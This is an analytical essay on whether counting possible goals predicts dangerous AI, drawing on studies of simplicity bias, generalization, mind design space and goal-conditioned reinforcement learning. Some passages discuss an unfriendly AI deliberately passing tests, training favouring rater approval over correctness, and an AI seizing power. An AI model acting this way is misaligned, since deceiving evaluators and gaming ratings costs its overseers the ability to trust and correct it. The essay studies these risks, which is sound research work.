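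If an unfriendly AI would deliberately pass every test, however, passing is equally likely whatever the AI's goals, so the odds stay at a million to one against. The answer then depends on a person's starting odds, which are the part of the argument with the weakest support. Other evidence could still change the odds, such as an inspection of the AI's internal workings or a better account of which goals training tends to produce.

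*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a network's learning biases could lead it to a simple, dangerous solution even if the training data make perfectly aligned behaviour the best solution, because human values involve so many exceptions and subtle distinctions. Belrose and Pope, by contrast, expect learning biases to make scheming less likely. Both views are about the effects of training, so counting possible goals can't show which is right.

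### Animals with legs

We can test these uses of counting on a case from biology where we know the outcome. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few would produce one with legs, though nobody has counted them. Legs require a particular arrangement of bone, muscle and nerve, while a brain could be part of a body of almost any shape. Someone who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to have no legs.

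Nearly every land animal as intelligent as a mouse has legs, and insects and the ancestors of mammals evolved them separately. Almost any measure on genomes that wasn't designed with legs in mind would have given legs little weight, so it would have been a poor guide to what evolution produced. But someone who then learned that animals have to cross the ground to find food and escape predators would have reached the right answer from almost any starting odds, because that is information about selection.

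The example doesn't show that friendly goals will be common among AI systems. Legs spread because they helped the animals that had them, and only real legs could provide that help. Friendly goals would spread for a similar reason only if training rewarded the goals themselves, or something that an AI couldn't easily produce without them. Selection can also favour different traits when the surroundings change. Whales, for example, descend from four-legged land animals that lost their hind legs after moving into the sea.

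## Which functions do neural networks actually learn?

Training adjusts a network's parameters according to how well its outputs score, so it acts directly on the function the network computes and affects goals only through that function. Counting possible functions is no better than counting possible goals at predicting what training will produce, because a count ignores how likely each possibility is. For functions, however, researchers have measured some of these likelihoods.

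### From parameters to functions

Every setting of a network's parameters gives one function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings give the same function. In the earlier toy network, four pairs of numbers gave $12x$ and only one gave $49x$.

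A real network consists of units, each of which typically multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the parameters that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two units in a layer along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 40 units can be ordered in about $8 \times 10^{47}$ ways.

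Rescaling and reordering multiply the number of settings about equally for nearly every function, so they don't favour any of them. But slack favours functions that leave more parameters free. A network will output 0 for every input if one parameter near the end is negative enough, and then thousands of others can take almost any value. A function with no pattern in its outputs needs precise values for most of the parameters. Short programs likewise had an advantage among the 10-bit strings because they left more bits free.

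### Seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this effect in a network small enough for them to identify each function exactly. It took seven inputs and gave one output, all of them 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of inputs, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network had two layers of 40 units between input and output, and the researchers checked that it could compute almost all of these functions.

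They then set the parameters at random, without any training, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function came out. If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

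where $r$ is a function's rank. By this formula the commonest function turns up about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

The common functions were all simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs in a row and used a compression method to estimate how short a description the row had. A row of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, and so does a row that alternates between 0 and 1. They compared the results with a bound from earlier work on maps of many kinds:

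$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the estimated description length of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

The idea behind the bound is that if the map is easy to describe, a likely function must have a short description. From the description of the map, one could in principle work out how likely each function is and list them all, starting with the most likely. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can't be lower than 1,000th on the list, so its position takes only about ten bits to write down. The description of the map and those ten bits together form a short description of the function.

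This reasoning doesn't prove that a map is biased, since a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy the bound. The evidence for bias in neural networks comes from experiments. The bound also sets only a maximum probability for each function, so a simple function can still be rare.

Random networks do not always compute simple functions, either. If the formula for $P(r)$ holds for every function, half of all draws land among the likeliest $2^{64}$ functions, which are about one in 18 quintillion of the total, and the other half land among the rest. Each complicated function is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they still account for a significant share of draws.

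Training data can remove most of that other half. Suppose the right function has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up at random, and every wrong network has an even chance of matching each training example. After 20 examples, only about one wrong network in a million still fits, so networks that compute the right function outnumber the remaining wrong ones by about 1,000 to 1. (In practice, wrong functions often resemble the right one and take more examples to rule out.) If the right function had only a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance, wrong networks would still vastly outnumber the right ones after the same 20 examples. Consistent with this, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the network they trained generalized well when the target function was simple and badly when it was complicated.

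Larger networks that classify photographs show signs of the same bias. By one estimate, a random network is many orders of magnitude more likely to reproduce the true labels of 10,000 images than a partly scrambled version of those labels.

### No free lunch

A bias like this improves predictions on some problems only by worsening them on others. Suppose a learner is given the correct outputs for 100 of the 128 inputs. Each of the other 28 outputs could be 0 or 1, so $2^{28}$ functions, about 268 million, fit the data. For any unseen input, half of those functions output 1. If each function is equally likely to be the true one, no prediction method can be right more than half the time on average on the unseen inputs.

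That is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems. In another version, every learning method has some source of data on which it will probably do badly. The theorems are correct, and their assumptions resemble those of the counting arguments about AI goals. Gyges makes this comparison and remarks that such reasoning would seem to rule out phone autocorrect. Autocorrect works because people don't type random strings of letters. The average over all functions consists almost entirely of functions without any pattern, which people rarely want to learn.

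Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, describes one kind of structure that all practical problems share. Adding two thousand-digit numbers is a function of 2,000 inputs, but each step of the usual method needs only two digits and a carry. Poggio calls a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down in this way into steps that each take a few inputs, however many inputs the whole function has. He argues that every function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time has this form. (A "reasonable time" is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

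Such functions are a tiny fraction of all possible functions. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ Boolean functions of 100 inputs, and the exponent is about $10^{30}$. Circuits of a million two-input gates can compute at most about $2^{44,000,000}$ of them. Sparse functions also need far fewer parameters to approximate. Poggio estimates that a typical smooth function of 1,000 variables needs about $10^{1000}$ parameters for an accuracy of 0.1. If the function breaks down into steps with two inputs each, the same formula gives about 100 parameters per step.

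This explains how networks of a practical size can represent useful functions, but not how training finds them. A good cipher, for instance, is quick to compute, but it is designed so that nobody can work it out from examples. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, suggest that the functions people care about also provide useful signals for gradient descent early in training, but they describe this second principle as more of a conjecture.

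Compositional sparsity also provides very little information about an AI's goals. Poggio points out that it must hold for every function an AI system computes, because AI systems run on digital computers. A paperclip maximizer and a kind AI would both compute compositionally sparse functions if they could run on real computers.

### Bad networks close to good ones

Random sampling shows which functions are produced by the most parameter settings, but developers train networks with gradient descent, which might add its own bias toward certain functions.

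In the experiment with deliberately bad networks that Belrose and Pope cite, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*) trained a network in the ordinary way to distinguish two intertwined spirals of points, and saved its parameters after every tenth pass through the data. They then searched for a bad network starting from each saved set of parameters, and found one close by every time.

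They did the same with photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network and a sabotaged one both classified every training image correctly, but on new images the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the sabotaged one 28.2%. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, a 2017 paper, had already produced bad networks in a similar way and reported that ordinary random starting points always led to good networks.

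Huang and colleagues explain this by the volume of parameter space around each solution. Small changes to a good network's parameters barely affect its performance on the training examples, but they ruin a bad network's performance. The difference in width between good and bad regions looks modest in any one direction, but it compounds across the many directions in parameter space. If a good region is 1% wider than a bad one in each of 10,000 directions, its volume is $1.01^{10,000}$ times as large, which is about $10^{43}$. A search through parameter space is then far more likely to end up in the good region. They also trained a network with 13 methods, two of which didn't use gradients, and it generalized fairly well with all of them.

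The training method and the starting point still make a difference. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting points from which ordinary training reaches a network that generalizes badly. These starting points can be constructed without knowing the true labels. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026), a method that uses the curvature of the loss tended to settle in narrow regions, where networks fit the training data very well but generalize poorly.

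### Random sampling against gradient descent

Neural networks may generalize well partly because of gradient descent and partly because good solutions are common. According to the volume hypothesis, parameter settings that generalize well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data perfectly. If so, almost any search that finds a perfect fit would find a network that generalizes well. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two earlier tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein guessed parameters at random until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a method from physics, and mostly found support for the hypothesis.

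Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either $-1$ or $+1$. Guessing parameters at random would not find a perfect fit to hundreds of images, so they used a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time. A penalty makes the walk less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The size of the penalty needed for each combination shows how common that combination is.

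The table gives the basic network's results on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Each set has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. "Random" is the test accuracy of the most common kind of network among those that fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothes: random | Clothes: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
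| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A random network that fits 600 images does far better than guessing, even though the method used to find it did not favour good generalization. Its ability to generalize must therefore come from the structure of the network and from the data. Gradient descent improves generalization considerably further, especially when data are scarce. Its advantage mostly shrinks as the training set grows, though in one deeper network it grew again between 300 and 600 digits. The result suggests that gradient descent explains some, but not all, of why networks generalize. These are small networks of an unusual kind, and 600 images is very little data, so it would be rash to extend the trend to modern language models.

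Training also misses solutions that are better than the ones it finds. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on all 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits with networks trained on only 1% of them. The networks trained on the full set also fit the small set and did far better on new images, but training on the small set never produced such a network. The region of nearby weight settings that still fit the small set was much smaller around the better networks. Adding data shrank the regions around both kinds of network, but it shrank those around the worse networks faster.

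Neural network training tends to find the functions that take up the most parameter space among those that fit the data, and these may not be what the developers wanted. It rarely finds the bad functions that exist nearby, but it also misses better ones.

### Small weights and short programs

There is a more direct link between training and description length. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that, for one class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function are a measure of its shortest program:

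$$\min_{\theta\ \text{computes}\ f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The left side measures the total size of the weights $\theta$, in units based on $\delta$, the smallest nonzero size a weight can have. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as functions become more complex. A function whose shortest program takes about a million bits needs roughly 52,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size. Each weight can account for about 20 bits because its position in a large grid of mostly zero weights also carries information.

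The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, have as much working memory as they need, and store each weight with fixed precision. Some current models are designed this way, but many aren't. More importantly, the theorem describes only the single best network and doesn't establish whether gradient descent will ever reach it.

Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs in these networks, as they favour simple functions in the seven-input network, and got a partly negative answer. As networks with independently drawn weights grow larger, either almost none of them have small weights, or almost all of them run without producing any output. A preference for small weights and the slack in a random network may therefore be two different sources of simplicity.

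### The missing theorem

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that it is incomplete to explain neural networks' generalization by saying that they are biased toward simple functions, in line with Occam's razor.

Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns a whole class of functions. If a learner can only choose from a class too limited to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck, and performance on new data will probably be similar. Modern networks don't meet this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. In a 2017 experiment, standard networks learned the labels of their training images almost perfectly even when researchers had assigned those labels at random.

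In newer explanations, training instead picks a simple function from all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with success on new data. They also doubt that a function's simplicity is a fixed property, since the length of its description depends on the language used. Counting adjustable numbers doesn't solve the problem. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one, $\alpha$, but adjusting it can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at suitably chosen points. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method.

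Musat's paper, which came out later in the year, bounds the error of networks that fit their training data. If a network of the kind it covers fits $n$ training examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples is probably below roughly its description length in bits divided by $n$. A network that takes a million bits to describe and fits 100 million examples would get at most about 1% of new examples wrong, ignoring smaller terms. This result doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't show that a network with a short description will fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about earlier bounds of this kind, which give useful numbers only when the data happen to suit the chosen way of describing networks.

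They consider several ways to justify the assumption. The world may be simple, though that is a very large claim. People may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the assumption may hold only for certain kinds of data, such as photographs, whose statistics have a particular structure.

Networks return some functions far more often than others, and they generalize on many real tasks. The objection is consistent with both findings, but it means that we can't conclude a function is the right one just because training favours it. We also have to look at the task. There is plenty of evidence that this inference is usually safe for photographs, but that evidence doesn't carry over to goals.

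### When the simplest function is a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied a case in which simplicity and the right answer come apart. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a function $p$ after $N$ examples is

$$\text{total bits} = L(p) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given } p)$$

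where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the function itself. They estimated this cost from how quickly a network learns the function, so "simple" here means easy for that kind of network to learn.

The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. The digit's shape determined the label, but each picture also had a colour that often matched the correct label and a small watermark that provided more information about the label to a network that had memorized many patterns. To illustrate the formula, suppose the three kinds of function have the following made-up penalties.

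| What the function uses | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Cheapest when $N$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | below 3,000 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | between 3,000 and 90,000 |
| Watermark as well | 10,000 | 0.1 | above 90,000 |

With little data, the network learns the colour shortcut because it offers the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. With more data, the shortcut's mistakes add up until they outweigh the extra complexity of learning shape, so the network learns shape instead. With still more data, even the small gain in accuracy from the watermarks outweighs the complexity of learning them all, and the network comes to depend on clues that will stop working when the watermarks change.

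Marty and colleagues trained real networks on training sets of different sizes and tested which feature each one relied on. The sizes at which the networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change. The theory also assumes that each candidate function uses its own feature, which is true of few real tasks. Still, this is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can help or hurt, depending on the data, and that more data of the same kind isn't always better.

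### From functions to goals

The agent that learned to go right instead of looking for the coin had found a shortcut of this type. Langosco and colleagues trained it on the video game CoinRun, where going right worked just as well during training and didn't require recognizing coins. When they moved the coin, the agent was still good at getting past obstacles but went to the wrong place.

The compression formula gives a rough idea of why moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough. Suppose that recognizing coins adds 1,000 bits to the agent's description. If the coin never moves, the shortcut never fails, so recognizing coins saves no bits however long training lasts. If the coin moves in 2% of rounds and each failure takes 5 bits to encode, recognizing coins makes up for the added 1,000 bits after 200 failures, or 10,000 rounds. This is only an analogy, because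 the agent learned from rewards and not from labelled examples, but it suggests that a few examples that separate two goals can matter more than many that don't.

A bias toward certain functions doesn't by itself imply a bias toward certain goals. A grandmaster and a beginner both want to win at chess but choose different moves in the same positions, so the same goal can produce many functions. One function can also fit several goals, as the agent's did until the coin was moved. The networks in the experiments on random parameters classified digits, pictures of clothes and strings of bits, and none had anything people would normally call a goal.

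Some of these conclusions also apply to goals. Training doesn't treat all functions that fit the data as equally likely, so there is no reason to treat all the goals that fit as equally likely, as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues. A goal that takes a long list of arbitrary exceptions to state is an unlikely result unless something in the training data favors those exceptions. Someone who wanted an AI with such a goal could presumably still get one by rewarding that goal, just as Huang and colleagues got bad networks by rewarding mistakes. The bias in training therefore makes such an AI less likely without undermining the claim that one could exist.

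It is much harder to say which of the plausible goals the bias favours. Marty and colleagues argue that what a network has already learned makes some functions easier to learn, and they suggest that this is part of what early training on varied data achieves. A language model trained on a lot of text about honesty may need few extra bits to learn honesty as a goal. But its training text also covers flattery, cheating in exams and telling judges what they want to hear. "Do what these people want" and "do what gets a high score from these people" may both be short, and calling one of them simpler means little without specifying what simplicity is measured relative to.

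Another limit of the results on generalization is that Musat's bound, like most results in learning theory, assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The bound therefore doesn't cover situations that differ from training in some important way, such as a first real opportunity to seize power. Two functions can agree on everything that training is likely to contain and still disagree in such a situation. The experiments show that the function a network learns isn't arbitrary off the training data, but it could follow a systematic rule that we don't want, such as going right.

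Errors in the training signal can favor a function that optimizes for raters' approval over one that optimizes for correctness. Suppose that people rating an AI's answers make a predictable mistake 1% of the time, perhaps by preferring a confident answer to a correct one. A function that optimizes for correctness mispredicts that 1% of ratings, and correcting its predictions takes about 0.08 bits per rating. A function that optimizes for approval avoids these errors but has to include a model of the raters' weakness, which might take an extra 800 bits. Optimizing for correctness therefore takes fewer bits in total until there are about 10,000 ratings, after which optimizing for approval takes fewer, and every further rating from the same people widens the gap.

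## Do the minds we can build fill only a small region?

If training strongly favours some functions over others, the AI systems that developers can produce may all lie in a small part of mind design space. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the parody about addition, argued in 2023 that they do. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had compared the space of minds to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, and people to cars of one make and model with the same engine and slightly different paint.

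Pope replied that real data almost never fill a high-dimensional space like a sphere. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of a teapot turning on a stand all lie along one curve, because the angle alone determines each one. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, a manifold. Pope expects the powerful minds that anyone could build in the near future to lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible minds.

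One reason is that few learning processes work well. Researchers have tried many alternatives to the standard approach, such as networks that edit their own parameters, and most gave worse results. The human brain and the leading AI systems both seem to learn a model of the world mainly by prediction, then use a smaller amount of reward to direct it. Most of the researchers weren't trying to copy the brain. The choice of data is also limited, because only human text, mostly from the web, has been plentiful enough. Pope thinks the data shape a mind more than the learning process does, because the data contain far more information. An AI that learns from human text should therefore be more like a human than the size of mind design space suggests.

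One commenter accepted Pope's geometry but thought it was compatible with Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny dot. Minds might vary in 40 dimensions, while humans differ from one another in only three of them, the same number in which paint colours vary. If each dimension has ten distinguishable settings, there are $10^{40}$ kinds of mind on the surface, and only 1,000 of them are human.

Pope answered that training on humanlike data can bring an AI very close to humans in the dimensions that matter for values and behaviour, even if it lacks many quirks of human mental architecture. The disagreement is therefore about where on the surface AI systems lie. The number of dimensions can't settle that, because points on a low-dimensional surface can still be far apart, like the two ends of a long thread.

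### What the forty dimensions measure

The figure of 40 comes from an experiment that Pope cited. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, trained networks to classify images and saved the parameters after every pass through the data. They calculated the 40 directions in which the saved parameters had varied most, each a combination of all the parameters. Then they trained again from the same starting point, changing the parameters only along those directions. Trained this way, a network with 28.5 million parameters classified 70.2% of new images correctly, compared with 68.9% after ordinary training. Pope described the result as a classifier for ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, but the runs with 40 directions used a collection of much smaller pictures, and the ImageNet runs used 120 directions.

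The experiment shows that one training run follows a nearly flat path, but not that all runs end up on the same small surface. Li and colleagues could choose such good directions only because they had already trained the full network for 50 to 100 passes through the data. In a test on a network with 78,330 parameters, 15 directions found this way gave 85.2% accuracy, while an earlier method that chose nearly 8,000 directions at random reached only 58.4%.

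Separately trained networks are a better test of Pope's claim. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, compared the parameters of more than 1,200 models and found that, among models with the same architecture, most of the variation in each layer lay in a few shared directions. They extracted 16 such directions from about 500 image classifiers and used them to rebuild five held-out classifiers. The rebuilt versions averaged 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals. A different set of models performed far worse when rebuilt from the leftover directions.

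Many of the models in the collection had started from the same trained network, which would make them similar anyway. Nine networks trained from scratch are more informative, and their accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. Kaushik and colleagues could not compare different architectures by their parameters. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) avoids that problem by comparing the probabilities that networks assign to possible answers. It found that networks with many architectures, sizes and training methods stayed on one manifold as they learned, and that larger networks moved along a similar path faster.

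These results support Pope's view that trained networks are far from randomly scattered, but they are much weaker evidence that trained networks behave alike. The 500 image classifiers, which included some for medical and satellite images, had different abilities even though their parameters shared a few directions. A new classifier within the shared directions still had about 10,000 numbers to adjust. If each number could take only two values, that would allow $2^{10,000}$ different networks, which leaves plenty of room for different goals.

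### Searching outward from existing systems

Gyges reaches a conclusion similar to Pope's, but argues from how developers work rather than from geometry. The nearest thing to drawing a mind at random is a large untrained neural network, which produces nothing or noise. Developers instead start from human-produced data and existing AI systems, and look for something a little better. They can study each system before building the next. On this view, the useful questions are which minds developers can reach by such steps and whether they know enough to choose among them.

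Gyges thinks it would be hard to make a capable AI without giving it a lot of information about human values, because developers would have to leave out all of language. Pure mathematics and some kinds of training in which AI systems compete with each other are exceptions, since they have little to do with human values. Gyges also accepts that developers could get into serious trouble if they misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood their current systems.

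Small changes can also add up. If each generation of AI kept 95% of the previous one's humanlike traits, 20 generations would keep about 36% ($0.95^{20}$) and 50 would keep about 8%. Developers could notice and correct the drift, but only if they were measuring the traits that were changing. The fact that early systems are close to humans is good evidence about the next system but weaker evidence about a system many generations later, especially if later generations rely less on human text.

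### The cost of keeping every goal open

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the researcher Beren Millidge gives a different reason to expect only some combinations of intelligence and goals. The argument is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that one finished AI could switch between arbitrary goals. Millidge distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that developers could build an AI for any goal.

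An AI that can switch goals freely works like the factory planner described earlier. Its world model, which makes the predictions, is separate from its reward function, which scores them, so anyone can replace the reward function without changing the rest. But searching through predictions at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a policy instead, which goes straight from a situation to an action. The policy stores the results of planning done in advance, during training, for one reward function.

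Suppose a robot enters a building and turns left or right at each of two junctions to reach one of four rooms. Turning left twice leads to a room with steel, and turning right and then left leads to a room with medicine. Developers train the robot with a reward for reaching the steel, then change the reward to reaching the medicine.

| | Planner with a world model | Policy trained for steel |
|---|---|---|
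| What it has to learn | What is in all four rooms | "Left, left" |
| Work on each trip | Compare four routes | Recall two turns |
| After the reward changes | Compares the routes again and goes to the medicine | Goes to the steel until someone retrains it |

The gap in computation grows quickly with the size of the building. With 20 junctions on each route, there are 1,048,576 rooms. A planner that checked every route would have to evaluate all of them, while the policy would still need to look up only 20 turns. A real planner would use shortcuts, such as following the smell of machine oil. But a shortcut for finding steel is useless for finding medicine, so it makes the planner harder to redirect too.

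Millidge adds that training for one reward can narrow what an AI knows. The robot with the policy may never have learned that the building contains medicine, and changing its reward could not recover information it never stored. A fully flexible AI would have to learn and keep facts that are useless for its present goal, in case they became useful for a later one. Millidge therefore expects developers to choose designs between full flexibility and full specialization, depending on how many tasks they want one system to do.

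Commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and that Millidge had put the distinction between design and runtime in a footnote. Millidge agreed and moved the distinction into the main text. The objection is right about the existence claim. The difficulty argument doesn't refute the no-extra-difficulty claim either, because developers who had rewarded the robot for reaching medicine from the start would have got "right, left" just as easily.

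In practice, developers can't train for every goal equally easily. Yudkowsky has used the example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope points out that nobody has done this, so there are no examples to learn from, whereas there are many examples of people being helpful or following instructions. Pope argues that developers can generally instil a tendency better when more data demonstrates it. If so, humanlike goals have an advantage that doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence.

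That advantage depends on developers continuing to train on human examples. One commenter on Millidge's post concluded that an AI becomes easy to align with whatever its training resembles. An AI trained for conversation would readily learn to converse in a friendly way, while one trained to win long strategy games would more readily learn to seek power.

### One model for many rewards

Some researchers have tried to get the flexibility of a planner with little more computation than a policy needs. They have the system learn, before anyone specifies a reward, where each way of behaving tends to lead. Suppose a robot that habitually turns left will visit the steel store 9 times and the medicine store once, while one that turns right will visit them 2 and 6 times. If each visit to the steel store earns a point, turning left is better, by 9 points to 2. If each visit to the medicine store also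 earns 2 points, the robot can work out without further practice that turning right is better, by 14 to 11.

A realistic robot can be in far too many situations to list the visits to each one, so the researchers compress the list. One approach, successor features, describes every situation by a fixed set of features, such as speed and height, and can handle any reward that is a weighted sum of them. Forward-backward representations learn their own features. For each situation $s$, the model learns a short list of numbers $B(s)$, and for each action $a$ it learns another list $F$ that summarizes where the action leads. Someone who wants to give the model a reward $r$ supplies scores for a sample of situations, and the model computes

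$$z = \text{average of } B(s)\,r(s), \qquad \text{value of action } a = F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, $B$ could be (1, 0) for the steel store and (0, 1) for the medicine store. If the rewards are 1 point for steel and 2 for medicine, and the sample contains each store once, $z$ is (0.5, 1). Turning left is then worth 9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 5.5, and turning right is worth 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 7. These are half the earlier scores, so they rank the turns the same way. $F$ also depends on $z$, because where an action leads depends on what the robot will do next.

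*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a forward-backward model can in theory represent any reward function, while successor features can represent only rewards built from the preset features. But *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the forward-backward model is generally suboptimal for goals that don't reduce to adding up points for each situation, such as visiting both stores equally often. If each visit earns the same number of points, a robot that visits only the steel store can score just as well as one that visits both equally.

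The most detailed test so far is on a simulated human body with 69 controls. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Meta Motivo, on practice in the simulator and about 29 hours of recorded human movement. They then tested it, without retraining, on 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. On average it earned 61% as much reward as separate models they trained from scratch for each function. A version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million earned 72%.

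Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested a planner, which they gave an ideal model of the simulated world because planners with learned models had done badly. It scored about 18% more than the smaller Meta Motivo, but took at least 30 minutes for an episode that Meta Motivo completed in 12 seconds, including the time to process the new reward. The specialists beat both. These results fit Millidge's argument well, because the flexible systems gave up either speed or performance. But the sacrifice was moderate, and it shrank when Meta Motivo got bigger.

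The range of tasks such a model can do depends on its experience. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward methods do better than successor features in a wider range of settings, but need good exploration. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on a fixed dataset can lead to errors outside that data. Meta Motivo had trouble with movements on the ground, which were very different from its training recordings. It also couldn't navigate or handle objects, because it could sense only its own body.

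The approach has since moved from simulation to real machines. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a single policy that controls a humanoid robot and can be given movements to copy, poses to reach or rewards to maximize without retraining. *OMG* (2026) points out that such models mostly learn skills close to basic movement control. A robot that can take on a new reward in seconds is therefore good evidence that one system can serve many goals, but not yet that a system can serve every goal a highly intelligent agent might have.

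### Is there a slot for the goal?

The $z$ in Meta Motivo is a goal slot, a separate component that holds a goal, which someone can replace without changing the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, so they doubt that trained networks generally have anything like a goal slot. On the opposing view, a goal is one of the causes of an agent's behaviour.

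Each view fits some familiar things. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 25 makes the same machine heat the room to 25. A river flows around almost any obstacle on its way to the sea, so describing it as trying to reach the sea would predict its course fairly well, but it has no part that someone could adjust to make it try to reach a mountain. Trained AI systems can fall anywhere between these two cases.

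A practical test is whether someone can change an agent's goal without supplying new skills. The planner in the building passes because it finds its own way to the medicine once it has the new reward. The policy fails because an engineer who overwrites "left, left" with "right, left" would already have to know the way to the medicine.

Language models partly pass this test, because the same model will pursue very different tasks when its instructions change. One commenter on Millidge's post suggested that such models can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, and so any goal that a human might plausibly have. However, something in the model's parameters determines whether it follows an instruction, how far it will go to carry it out, and what it does when the instruction is vague.

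Meta Motivo shows the same division in a simpler form. When 50 people compared its movements with those of the specialists on the reward tasks, they judged Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of cases and the specialists more natural in 4%, although both did what the task intended about equally often. That naturalness came from the recordings of people, which had shaped how the model pursued every reward, and not from $z$. The specialists had learned from reward alone and found effective ways to move that looked much less human. This supports Pope's claim that data from humans make a system more humanlike, at least in style, and suggests that this style may be lost when reward replaces those data.

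If most AI systems have no goal slot, it is misleading to picture training as filling one with a randomly chosen goal, or to expect that engineers could remove a bad goal and keep the abilities. But a system without a goal slot could still be dangerous. A policy that reliably turned whatever it found into paperclips would do the same harm whether a goal caused its behaviour or was only a way of describing it.

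Lacking a separate slot for its goal wouldn't make an AI alien, either. Carlsmith points out that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of rules of thumb rather than from one separate goal. He thinks we should compare humans and AI systems by what the whole system does, not by how similar the parts are.

### Shared knowledge and shared aims

Even without a goal slot, AI systems might end up with similar goals if they came to understand the world in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A network's representation of something is the pattern of numbers it produces internally in response. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same things as similar, for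 example by placing wolves nearer to dogs than to teapots. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations grow more alike because all the networks are learning about the same world.

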